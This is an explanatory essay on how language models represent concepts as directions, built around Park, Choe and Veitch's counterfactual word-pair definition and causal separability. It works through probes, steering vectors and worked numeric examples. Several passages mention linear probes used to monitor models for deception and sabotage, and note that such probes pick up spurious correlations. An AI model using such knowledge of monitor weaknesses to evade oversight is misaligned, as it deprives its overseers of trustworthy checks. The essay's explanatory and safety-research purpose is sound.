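# Causal separability and the definition of concept directions by counterfactual word pairs

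## Word vectors, directions and counterfactuals

A language model stores words as lists of numbers. Researchers who study the inside of such models often subtract the list for "king" from the list for "queen" and take the result to stand for gender. Both words mean a monarch, one male and one female, so the subtraction should cancel the monarchy and leave the gender. This requires the two words to differ in gender and in nothing else that the numbers reflect. It must also be possible to change gender while the word's other properties, such as its language, stay the same. Two concepts that can vary independently in this way are "causally separable". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built both requirements into a definition of what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction.

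### Tokens and vectors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. In a standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

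The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are often split into more pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens. "King" and "king" are separate tokens. LLaMA-2, the model that Park and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. They used only words that form a single token, since a word split into pieces has no single stored vector to subtract.

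A vector is an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis for each number. The simplest way to get a vector for a word is to count the words that appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from Wikipedia, where "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. The vector for "cherry" is then (442, 8, 2). The same three counts give (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". Modern systems learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, so the individual numbers no longer have a clear meaning, but the vectors still depend on which words appear near each other. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" can therefore reflect any difference in how people use the two words, whether or not it has to do with gender.

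Comparisons of two vectors usually start with the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions, but it also grows with the vectors' lengths, and frequent words have longer count vectors. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of "information" is 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

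Cosine similarity can also compare difference vectors. A difference vector is the vector of the second word in a pair minus the vector of the first. If "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have a cosine similarity near 1, they point in nearly the same direction, even if one is twice as long as the other.

### From vectors to next-word probabilities

A large language model uses two kinds of vector in its last step. It stores an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, which stays fixed after training. It also computes a context vector from the text so far and updates it with each new token. Park and colleagues call the output vector an "unembedding" and the context vector an "embedding".

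The softmax is the formula that turns the two into probabilities. The model takes the dot product of the context vector with every output vector, raises the number e (about 2.718) to each result so that everything is positive, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. With λ(x) for the context vector of a text x and γ(y) for the output vector of a token y:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′.

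An invented model has a vocabulary of three words and uses two numbers per vector. The first number represents royalty and the second femaleness, though real models do not come with such labels. The text so far is "Long live the", in a story about a man, and the context vector is (1, −0.5).

| Word | Output vector | Dot product | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 57% |
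| queen | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 35% |
| table | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 8% |

The difference vector from "king" to "queen" is (0, 1). Its dot product with the context vector is −0.5, so "queen" is e to the power −0.5, or about 0.61, times as probable as "king". For any two tokens in any model with this last step, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the dot product of the context vector with the difference between their output vectors, so the difference vector determines how the context affects their relative probability.

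### Analogies and the idea of a direction

Researchers were subtracting word vectors before large language models existed. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described a recent finding that they considered somewhat surprising. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to that of "Queen". This arithmetic treats the four words as corners of a parallelogram, which psychologists had proposed in 1973 as a model of how to solve analogies. For example, apple is to tree as grape is to vine, so subtracting "apple" from "tree" and adding "grape" should give a point near "vine".

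Mikolov and colleagues built a test of this vector arithmetic with 19,544 questions covering fourteen relations, among them brother to sister, walking to walked, and Athens to Greece. They excluded the question's own words from the search, which makes the test easier than it looks, and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest remaining word was exactly the right one. Their skip-gram method, which learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours, correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. An older recurrent network scored 9% and 36% when both used the same training text and 640 numbers per word. The arithmetic therefore worked for many word pairs besides king and queen, though it also failed on a large share of the questions.

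The finding remained influential because it suggests that a single vector might represent gender. If king − man + woman is close to queen, then queen − king is close to woman − man. These two pairs of words have little in common except the difference in gender, yet their difference vectors are nearly the same.

The same arithmetic can also produce stereotyped results. Jurafsky and Martin report that, in vectors trained on news text, the occupation closest to "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" is "homemaker". Either the step from "man" to "woman" includes social stereotypes as well as gender, or the vector for "computer programmer" was already skewed towards men. The arithmetic alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

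Over the following decade, the observation about word vectors grew into a general thesis about neural networks. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say the 2013 finding probably helped make the idea prominent. They credit Elhage and colleagues with the version that caught on in 2022, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. By the survey's count, 2 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 did in 2025. The thesis has exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. But many concepts do seem to have a direction, and Park and colleagues defined precisely what that means. The difference vectors of all pairs that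 differ only in the concept must point the same way, whatever their length.

### Probes and steering vectors

Most of the interest in concept directions comes from people who want to read a model's internal state or to change it.

A linear probe is the usual tool for reading a concept from a language model's internal vector. It is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and treats the total as a score for the concept. Training sets only the weights and the constant, while the language model stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes trained this way to detect sabotage and deception.

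A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the model's internal state, as the model runs, to change a concept in the output. In the three-word model above, adding (0, 1) to the context vector raises the probability of "queen" from 35% to 59% and leaves the odds between "king" and "table" unchanged.

Park and colleagues did the same to LLaMA-2 with the prompt "Long live the". They first converted their male-to-female direction from the output side to the context side, because the two kinds of vector need not share the same axes. Before the change, "king" was the most likely next word. A small push moved "Queen" and "queen" above it, and a larger one moved "king" out of the top five, which by then included "lady", "woman" and "women".

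Probes and steering are both attractive for safety work. Probes take little compute and require no change to the model, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out, so they are candidates for monitoring a model for signs of deception. Steering can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In a well-known case from 2024, which Lee and colleagues cite, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up pushed the model's output towards the bridge.

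Adding a vector that points in the wrong direction can change more than the intended concept. Suppose that in the three-word model the output vector of "queen" were (0.5, 1), because "queen" appeared in less royal contexts than "king" did. The difference vector would then be (−0.5, 1). Someone who added it to the context to make the text female would also unintentionally make the text less royal, cutting the odds of "king" against "table" from 7.4 to 2.7. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with probes for deception, which pick up spurious correlations and flag responses that are not deceptive.

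### Counterfactuals and interventions

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a clear example of how a probe can go wrong. If a probe is fitted only on contexts that call for a truthful answer, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes in every example. The probe may have learned to track either one, and finding out which requires examples where the two answers differ, not more data of the same kind.

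This example reflects a general distinction between observing that two things occur together and knowing what would happen if one of them were different. Suppose we have 100 sentences about monarchs, 80 about men and 20 about women. War comes up in 60 of the sentences about men and 5 of those about women, so we observe it in 75% of the former and 25% of the latter. If we rewrite each of the 80 sentences about men to be about a woman and change nothing else, war still comes up in 60 of them. Subtracting the average vector of the original men's sentences from that of the original women's sentences would therefore mix gender with war, whereas comparing each men's sentence with its rewritten version would not.

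Rewriting the sentences is an intervention because it sets one variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention doesn't require a human, and any suitably external causal process will do. The corresponding counterfactual states what value an outcome would have taken in a single case if one variable had been set differently and the others left alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and also entails the truth or the probability of counterfactual claims. Statistical association alone does neither. The slides for CS221M, a course on language models, give the example of a teacher who wants more students to pass the final exam. A classifier may separate those who passed from those who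 failed by the number of assignments they turned in, but it does not follow that making students turn in more would help.

"Left alone" here applies to the mechanisms, so variables that depend on the changed one can still change. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main formal frameworks, notes that structural models, which describe each variable by an equation, emphasize mechanisms that stay the same under intervention. To work out a counterfactual in such a model, we infer the background circumstances from what actually happened, set the chosen variable by hand, and let the remaining mechanisms run. For example, setting the gender to female in "The king raised his sword" gives "The queen raised her sword". The pronoun changes with the gender, while the sword stays because it does not depend on gender.

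Park and colleagues apply this reasoning to the output of a language model. They treat a concept such as gender as a hidden variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. If the word is "king" when the variable is male, then "queen" is the word that would have come out had the variable been female and everything else the same. But nobody has performed that intervention on English. Both words were already in the vocabulary, each with its own history of use, and anyone who pairs them assumes that the word an intervention on gender would produce exists and is "queen".

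## Defining a concept direction by pairs of words

Park and colleagues informally describe a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, a text can change from French to English and keep its meaning, or change from being about a man to being about a woman and keep its language. They use word pairs such as "king" and "queen" to specify a concept, and they take these pairs as given because nobody can observe which word an intervention on gender would have produced.

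Formally, W is the hidden variable that links the context to the next word. The definition covers only binary concepts, where W is either 0 or 1. Each concept has an order, so for male to female, 0 means male and 1 means female. Y(0) and Y(1) are the words that result when W is 0 and when W is 1, with everything else the same. The words depend on the rest of the situation. In a text about a monarch they could be "king" and "queen", and in a text about a stranger "man" and "woman".

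Since W is hidden, Park and colleagues also assume that the output word reveals the value of W. For example, if the word is "king", W was 0. They can then specify a concept by listing its pairs of words, without observing W. But the list has to pick out the right concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a single pair can correspond to several concepts. For instance, Park and colleagues use "bad" and "terrible" as a pair for the concept frequent to infrequent, meaning how common a word is. "Terrible" is also stronger than "bad", so the pair would fit a concept of intensity just as well.

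### One direction for all pairs

Let γ(y) again be the output vector of a word y. A vector γ̄ represents the concept W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, but γ̄ must be the same for all of them. If even one pair's difference vector points in a different direction, the concept has no direction in this strict sense.

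Park and colleagues call the positive multiples of a vector its cone, which is a ray starting at zero. A line would also include the negative multiples, so "queen" minus "king" and "man" minus "woman" could both count as examples of the same direction, although one goes from male to female and the other from female to male. The line would show that the pairs relate to gender but not which end is female, so someone who wanted to make a text more female would not know whether to add or subtract the vector.

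Because α can vary, the definition is weaker than the parallelogram behind the 2013 analogies, so a concept can have a direction even if the vector arithmetic misses the right word. Suppose "man" is (0, 0), "woman" is (0, 1), "king" is (1, 0) and "queen" is (1, 2), where the first number again represents royalty and the second femaleness. The difference vectors are (0, 1) and (0, 2), so both pairs share the direction (0, 1). But king − man + woman gives (1, 1), while "queen" is at (1, 2).

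Parallel difference vectors also remain parallel when the axes change. If we double the first number in every output vector and halve the first number in every context vector, the dot products and the model's probabilities stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it doesn't favor either version. The change alters angles between vectors, but parallel vectors stay parallel. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of question in general, using the example of the vector from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". It proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with the same next-word probabilities or in none of them.

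### From the direction to the odds of a word

Park and colleagues' first theorem connects the definition to linear probes. It concerns the log-odds of the second word in a pair, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the first word's. The log-odds are 0 when both words are equally likely and positive when the second is more likely.

Let λ be the context vector, and let S be the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. The derivation takes four steps.

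1. The softmax gives the two words the probabilities exp(λ · γ(Y(1))) / S and exp(λ · γ(Y(0))) / S.
2. Dividing the first by the second cancels S, which leaves exp(λ · γ(Y(1)) − λ · γ(Y(0))).
3. Taking the logarithm gives λ · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))).
4. By the definition, the difference in brackets equals α γ̄, so the log-odds are α (λ · γ̄).

The first three steps only prove the rule stated earlier for any two tokens. The last step is the one that uses the definition. It adds that a single set of weights, the numbers in γ̄, works for every pair that belongs to the concept. These weights do the same job as those of a linear probe, with α as a scale that depends on the pair. (Park and colleagues' explanation of the theorem gives "king" as the word whose probability rises with the score. With the order male to female, it should be "queen".)

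The following table applies the formula to three invented pairs. The first two have the direction (0, 1), and the third does not, because its female word is less royal than its male word.

| Difference vector | Log-odds in context (1, 0.7) | Log-odds in context (3, 0.7) | Log-odds in context (1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

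In the context (1, 0.7), the female word has a probability of 80% within the first pair and 67% within the second. Both probabilities depend only on the second number in the context vector, though to different degrees, so tripling the first number, which makes the context more royal, doesn't change them. In the third pair, the male word becomes more likely than the female word after the same change, even though the context is still female.

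Because α is always positive, the theorem implies that the log-odds of all pairs must have the same sign in any given context. If "queen" is more likely than "king", then "woman" must be more likely than "man", and "actress" more likely than "actor". English doesn't always work this way. When a man gives up his strongest piece in a chess game, "queen" is far more likely than "king", but there is no reason to expect "woman" rather than "man". Park and colleagues accept that in practice the pairs will share a direction only approximately.

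The theorem also covers only one pair at a time. It gives the probability of "queen" if we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch's poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, gives a shorter version, in which the log-odds of the concept itself are linear in the context. This does not follow if the pairs have different scales. With the four words above, the log-odds that the next word is female rather than male are 1.25 in the context (1, 0.7) and 0.94 in the context (−1, 0.7), even though both contexts have the same dot product with (0, 1). The log-odds are higher in the royal context because it gives more weight to "king" and "queen", which have a longer difference vector than the other pair.

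Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, avoid this problem with a stricter assumption. They divide the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral words, which have no value for the concept. After "He is my", for example, "father" and "mother" form a pair and "friend" is neutral. Each context has a single probability of female that applies to every pair, so the odds of "mother" against "father" equal the odds of "sister" against "brother". An ideal intervention on gender would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The 2023 definition has no condition for neutral words because it compares only the two words in a pair.

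### Pairs of contexts

Park and colleagues also define a direction for context vectors. Here the pairs are texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the context vectors of two such texts. The pair counts only if it meets two conditions:

- The second context makes the value W = 1 more probable than the first does.
- For every concept Z that is causally separable from W (roughly, one that can vary independently of it), the probability of Z given W is the same in both contexts.

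The concept has a context direction λ̄ if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄ for every pair that meets these conditions.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose that after "He is the" a model gives "king" a probability of 72%, the French "roi" 8%, "queen" 18% and the French "reine" 2%. The next word is then male with a probability of 80%, and French words have 10% of the probability within each gender. If "She is the" gives the same words, in the same order, 18%, 2%, 72% and 8%, the gender probabilities change but the French share within each gender stays at 10%, so the pair meets the condition for language. If "queen" had 64% and "reine" 16% after "She is the", the French share among female words would double to 20% and the pair would fail.

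The direction between such contexts, λ̄, works as a steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that its dot product is positive with the concept's own output direction and zero with the output direction of any causally separable concept. Adding a positive multiple of λ̄ to a context vector therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and does not change the log-odds of "roi" against "king", if all these directions exist.

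Pairs of this kind are hard to find because the second condition applies to every separable concept at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. For example, England has had far fewer ruling queens than kings, so changing "He" to "She" in the sentence about the monarch may also shift the model's predictions toward a different century. Park and colleagues report that such prompts are difficult to find, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that even people struggle to write them. That paper instead used translated sentences from books, in four language pairs. The resulting context directions aligned better with the output direction for the same pair of languages than with those for unrelated concepts. But translators change more than the language, so this is evidence about pairs that only approximately meet the conditions.

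Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by converting the output direction into a context direction, as they did for "Long live the". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that a difference vector and a linear probe are different kinds of mathematical object, though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. A difference between two contexts is a movement within the space of context vectors, whereas a probe assigns a score to each point in that space, as an output direction does when it acts on contexts.

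Suppose the output direction and the context direction of a concept are both (1, 1). The change of axes described above doubles the first number on the output side, giving (2, 1), and halves it on the context side, giving (0.5, 1). The model's probabilities stay the same, but the two directions no longer match. Converting one into the other requires a further assumption about the space, which Park and colleagues supply using causal separability.

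### Why Park and colleagues call it an ideal probe

If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to recognise French could also learn to detect references to men. Park and colleagues argue that the pair direction would not include this information about gender, because it comes from pairs that differ only in the concept. They suggest it might therefore be an ideal probe.

One experiment tested whether the direction works as a probe. It used passages of random length from Wikipedia, 218 in French and 214 in Spanish, and computed the dot product of each context vector with the direction for French to Spanish. The scores were negative for French and positive for Spanish, as the theorem predicts. The direction for male to female did not separate the two languages. This is a good result for a probe made from 35 pairs of words and no sentences. But French and Spanish are easy to distinguish,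 and the experiment didn't compare the pair direction with an ordinary probe on text in which language and gender were correlated. It therefore doesn't show that the pair direction is free of correlated concepts, as an ideal probe would be.

The argument for that depends on the pairs. The model learned the output vectors of "king" and "queen" from ordinary text, with all its correlations, and subtracting one from the other removes only what the two words share. Park and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 paper, where they write that it is generally unclear what makes an ideal probe or how best to find one, and assume that someone has already found a suitable probe.

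### The 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the definition on LLaMA-2 with 641 word pairs covering 27 concepts. Most of the pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka introduced BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016) to test vector arithmetic on a wider range of relations than the 2013 questions covered.

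| Concept | Example | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb to third person | accept, accepts | 32 | BATS |
| verb to -ing form | add, adding | 31 | BATS |
| verb to -ed form | accept, accepted | 47 | BATS |
| -ing form to third person | adding, adds | 27 | BATS |
| -ing form to -ed form | adding, added | 34 | BATS |
| third person to -ed form | adds, added | 29 | BATS |
| verb to adjective in -able | accept, acceptable | 6 | BATS |
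| verb to noun in -er | begin, beginner | 14 | BATS |
| verb to noun in -tion | compile, compilation | 8 | BATS |
| verb to noun in -ment | agree, agreement | 11 | BATS |
| adjective to un- | able, unable | 5 | BATS |
| adjective to -ly | according, accordingly | 18 | BATS |
| small to big | brief, long | 20 | ChatGPT-4 |
| thing to colour | ant, black | 21 | BATS |
| thing to part | bus, seats | 13 | BATS |
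| country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 | online list |
| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 | ChatGPT-4 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 | BATS |
| lower to upper case | always, Always | 34 | ChatGPT-4 |
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 | BATS |
| adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 | BATS |
| adjective to superlative | bad, worst | 9 | BATS |
| frequent to infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 | ChatGPT-4 |
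| English to French | April, avril | 46 | ChatGPT-4 |
| French to German | ami, Freund | 35 | ChatGPT-4 |
| French to Spanish | année, año | 35 | ChatGPT-4 |
| German to Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | 22 | ChatGPT-4 |

The sources in the table follow the paper's appendix, which leaves 18 concepts for BATS. The main text credits BATS with 22.

BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations concern inflection (student, students), ten word formation (able, unable), ten dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and ten general knowledge, including capitals and male and female words. For inflection and word formation, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists under more than one part of speech, such as "walk" and "walks", which can be verbs or nouns. From the remaining pairs they chose the 50 most frequent in a collection of about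 five billion words. They kept ambiguous words in the other two groups, where there were fewer pairs to choose from. Excluding ambiguous words from the list of animals would have removed "dog" and "cat", which WordNet also lists as verbs, but left "aardvark".

Gladkova and colleagues looked for pairs of words that stand in the same relation, without requiring the two words to be alike in every other respect. Park and colleagues reused the pairs as counterfactual pairs, which do have to meet that requirement.

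The rule that every word must be a single token also removed many pairs. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", for example, so the word cannot form a pair with "prince". BATS has 50 pairs of male and female words, of which 11 remain. The plural concept has 63 pairs because BATS has one list for regular plurals and another for those with a change in spelling, such as "wife" and "wives". Five concepts have fewer than ten pairs, and the possessive concept has only four, although each output vector in the model has 4,096 numbers.

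The 27 concepts are not independent tests either. The first six in the table are all the pairings of four verb forms. For any one verb, the step from "add" to "added" is the step from "add" to "adding" plus the step from "adding" to "added". If two of these steps are similar in direction and length across verbs, the third will be too. The three concepts that link French, German and Spanish are related in the same way. The selection also leans towards grammar, which accounts for 15 of the 18 concepts from BATS.

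Many other concepts have no such list of pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a text is about an animal. "Dog" has no counterpart that is the same except for not being an animal. Truthfulness, which matters for detecting deception, is another example, because no pair of single words differs only in that one is true. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems apply only to the last layer of a model, where the softmax formula holds. Many probes and steering vectors work on earlier layers.

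### Averaging the pairs

Real difference vectors are never exactly parallel, so Park and colleagues have to estimate the direction. They take the average of the n difference vectors for a concept,

γ̃ = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))],

and rescale it to a standard length.

They cite earlier work for this choice, including *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016). A single pair is unreliable because each word has its own peculiarities. "Queen", for example, is also the name of a band, so it appears in many contexts where "king" does not. Drozd and colleagues compared the usual arithmetic, which uses one example pair, with an average over all the pairs in a relation except those held back for testing. Averaging raised the best mean accuracy on BATS from 28.1% to 34.4%. A method that also trained a classifier to recognise the right class of answer,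 such as capitals, reached 47.7%. Word vectors thus contain information about many relations that an average difference vector doesn't capture.

Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose three pairs have the difference vectors (0.5, 2), (−0.3, 1) and (−0.2, 1.5). Their average is (0, 1.5), because the differences in royalty, the first coordinate, cancel out. But if the female word were less royal by 0.5 in all three pairs, the average would be (−0.5, 1.5), and adding more pairs of the same kind would not remove the −0.5.

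The average difference also doesn't depend on which words are paired. It equals the average vector of all the second words minus the average vector of all the first words. If we matched "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen", the estimated direction would be the same. Pairing keeps the two lists balanced, with one monarch and one ordinary person in each. The individual pairs matter when researchers check whether the difference vectors align with the average.

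*Concepts Whisper* (2026) applied the method to single-token pairs in four small models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2b. The directions tended to lie where the vocabulary's output vectors vary most, and did so significantly more than the differences between 1,000 random token pairs. Directions for the same concepts in the models' internal activations showed the opposite tendency. This is another reason not to assume that a concept's output direction is also its direction inside the model.

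### What the definition takes for granted

The definition and its interpretation rest on three premises, each of which does a different job.

Defining a concept direction by pairs of words assumes that all pairs agree in direction. The theorem about log-odds needs only this assumption and the softmax formula. Another assumption is that the word reveals the value of the concept, which lets us read the odds of "queen" against "king" as odds of female against male. "King" does reveal a gender, at least if it refers to a person, but "sheep" doesn't reveal whether there is one or several, and "hit" can be present or past.

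The remaining premise is that each pair isolates a single concept. Park and colleagues need this premise to call the direction a direction for gender and to argue that it is better than an ordinary probe. Agreement between the pairs cannot establish it. If one pair has the difference vector (−0.5, 1) and another has (−1, 2), the vectors are parallel and the theorem holds for both, but their shared direction combines being female with being less royal.

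## What it means for two concepts to be causally separable

A pair of words can isolate one concept only if that concept can change while the others stay the same. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely and in isolation from the other. Their result that a steering vector for gender does not change other concepts applies only to concepts separable from gender. Two related papers define the term differently, and the three definitions lead to different classifications of fairly ordinary cases.

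### The four-word square

Park and colleagues define separability by the words a model could produce. They write Y(w, z) for the word that results when the concepts W and Z have the values w and z, with everything else the same. W and Z are causally separable if Y(w, z) is well-defined for every combination of values. For example, if W is male to female and Z is English to French, a text about a monarch gives the four words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

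| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| **Male** | king | roi |
| **Female** | queen | reine |

Moving down the table changes only the gender, and moving across it changes only the language. If a cell has to stay empty, the concepts are not separable. For example, English to French and English to Russian are not separable because no word can be both French and Russian.

This definition requires only that the four words exist, regardless of how often people use them or whether the step from "king" to "queen" has anything in common with the step from "roi" to "reine".

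### Splitting the output into parts

An earlier paper on image generators, which shares an author with Park and colleagues' paper, gives the term a stricter meaning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written prompt into an image. In their definition, an image Y is causally separable with respect to the concepts Z and W if there are unique quantities Y_Z, Y_W and ξ, each of which depends only on the image, such that

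1. Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, ξ) for some invertible and differentiable function g, and
2. p(y_Z, y_W, ξ | z, w) = p(ξ) p(y_Z | z) p(y_W | w).

Y_Z is the part of the image that expresses Z, Y_W is the part that expresses W, and ξ is everything else. The first condition means that the three parts make up the whole image and that we can recover them from it. The second means that each part depends only on its own concept. For example, if Z is artistic style and W is the subject, the program must be able to produce the brushwork without using information about whether the painting shows a cat or a building.

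Wang and colleagues need this condition to prove that each concept has its own place in the model's representation. They represent a prompt by its score, which is the direction to change an image's pixels to make the image more probable under that prompt. The proof has four steps.

1. The two conditions turn the probability of an image into a product of three factors. One depends on Z, one depends on W, and the last depends on neither.
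2. The logarithm turns the product into a sum.
3. The score is the gradient of this logarithm (its rate of change with respect to each pixel), so it is also a sum of three terms.
4. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline removes the term that depends on neither concept.

This leaves one term for Z and one for W. A change in style then affects only the style term, so someone can edit the style by replacing that term and keeping the rest.

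One test of this used 49 unlikely combinations of style and subject, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten people compared images made in three ways and judged which best matched both the style and the subject. They chose the edited images 48% of the time, images made by asking for the combination directly in the prompt 16% of the time, and images made by adding the score for the style without isolating the style term another 16%. In the remaining 20%, they considered all the images bad. Style and subject therefore seem to separate fairly well, even in combinations that are rare in the training data.

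### Deer and humans

The two definitions give different results for sex and species. The words "buck", "doe", "man" and "woman" cover all four combinations, so the concepts are separable by Park and colleagues' definition. They are not separable by Wang and colleagues' definition, at least in images. A male deer usually has antlers and a man does not, so no part of an image shows the subject's sex independently of its species. The program must use the species to draw the part that expresses "male".

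Wang and colleagues tested this example too. They worked out the part of the score that represents sex from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", and used it to edit a portrait of a nurse, taking the new value from the prompt "a man". The nurse did not become male. In a separate experiment, they had found the part for sex from "a man" and "a woman", and produced androgynous nurses by averaging a male and a female nurse. The method can therefore change a nurse's apparent sex when it starts from prompts about humans.

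The failure fits the theory, but the evidence for it is a few example images with no success rate. The prompts also differ in more than species, since the deer are standing on grass and the nurse is in a portrait.

It is also unclear how much the stricter definition requires of single words. Words don't vary continuously, so we have to drop the requirement that g is differentiable. Without it, any square of four different words satisfies the definition. For example, the labels "male" and "deer" together determine the word "buck", and each label depends on only one concept. Antlers become relevant again only when we look at the vectors, which may reflect how differently people write about bucks and men.

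### Influence between concepts

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies how three language models represent eight European languages. It takes its framework from Park and colleagues but describes two concepts as causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. This condition concerns how the concepts influence each other and doesn't mention the output.

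Sex and species meet the condition, because making the subject of a picture human instead of a deer doesn't change how likely it is to be male. But suppose an author told to write about a queen instead of a king tends to write less about war. Gender then influences whether the text is about war, so the condition fails, even though all four combinations exist, since both kings and queens can appear in texts with and without war.

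The reverse can also happen. French has two words for a friend, "ami" for a man and "amie" for a woman, while English has only "friend". Translating a text doesn't change anyone's gender, but these three words can't form a square of four.

| Concepts | All four outputs exist | Output splits into parts | Changing one concept leaves the other's distribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language, for monarchs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
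| Sex and species, in images of deer and humans | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gender and war, if authors write less about war when the monarch is female | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Gender and language, for friends | No | No | Yes |

### What a shared direction adds

The deer example would satisfy Park and colleagues' definition of separability, which ensures that the words "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" all exist. It might not satisfy their definition of a concept direction, which requires the difference vector from "buck" to "doe" to be parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". If a model stores the sex of deer differently from the sex of humans, the two vectors point in different directions and sex has no concept direction.

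If both concepts in a square have a direction, there is a further consequence. Let g be the direction for male to female and l the direction for English to French. Writing each word for its output vector, we have

- queen − king = a g and reine − roi = b g,
- roi − king = c l and reine − queen = d l,

where a, b, c and d are positive numbers. There are two ways to get from "king" to "reine". Going through "queen" gives a g + d l, and going through "roi" gives b g + c l. These must be equal, because they start and end at the same points. If g and l are not parallel, it follows that a = b and c = d, so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

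Park and colleagues write that the difference vectors for king/queen and roi/reine may have different lengths. By this argument, the lengths can differ only if English to French has no exact direction for these words. The lengths for man/woman and king/queen can still differ if the step from commoner to monarch has no direction of its own.

Because the vectors form a parallelogram, they also have the structure that Wang and colleagues proved for scores. The vector for "reine" is the vector for "king" plus a gender part and a language part, and neither part depends on the other concept.

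### Words that do not fill the square

A single square shows that gender and language are separable for monarchs. The concepts are separable in general only if every situation has its own four words, and many don't.

"Friend" would have to fill both English cells, so the difference between the male and female English words would be zero, which is not a positive multiple of any direction. The language pairs cause another problem. If ami − friend = c l and amie − friend = d l, then amie − ami = (d − c) l, so the step from a male to a female friend in French would lie along the language direction.

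"Cousin" is worse, because the French word for a male cousin is also spelled "cousin". If the model uses one token for this spelling, that token fills three of the four cells, and only "cousine" is different. The vector from "cousin" to "cousine" would then have to represent both the change from male to female in French and the change from English to French for female cousins. The word also breaks the assumption that an output reveals the value of each concept.

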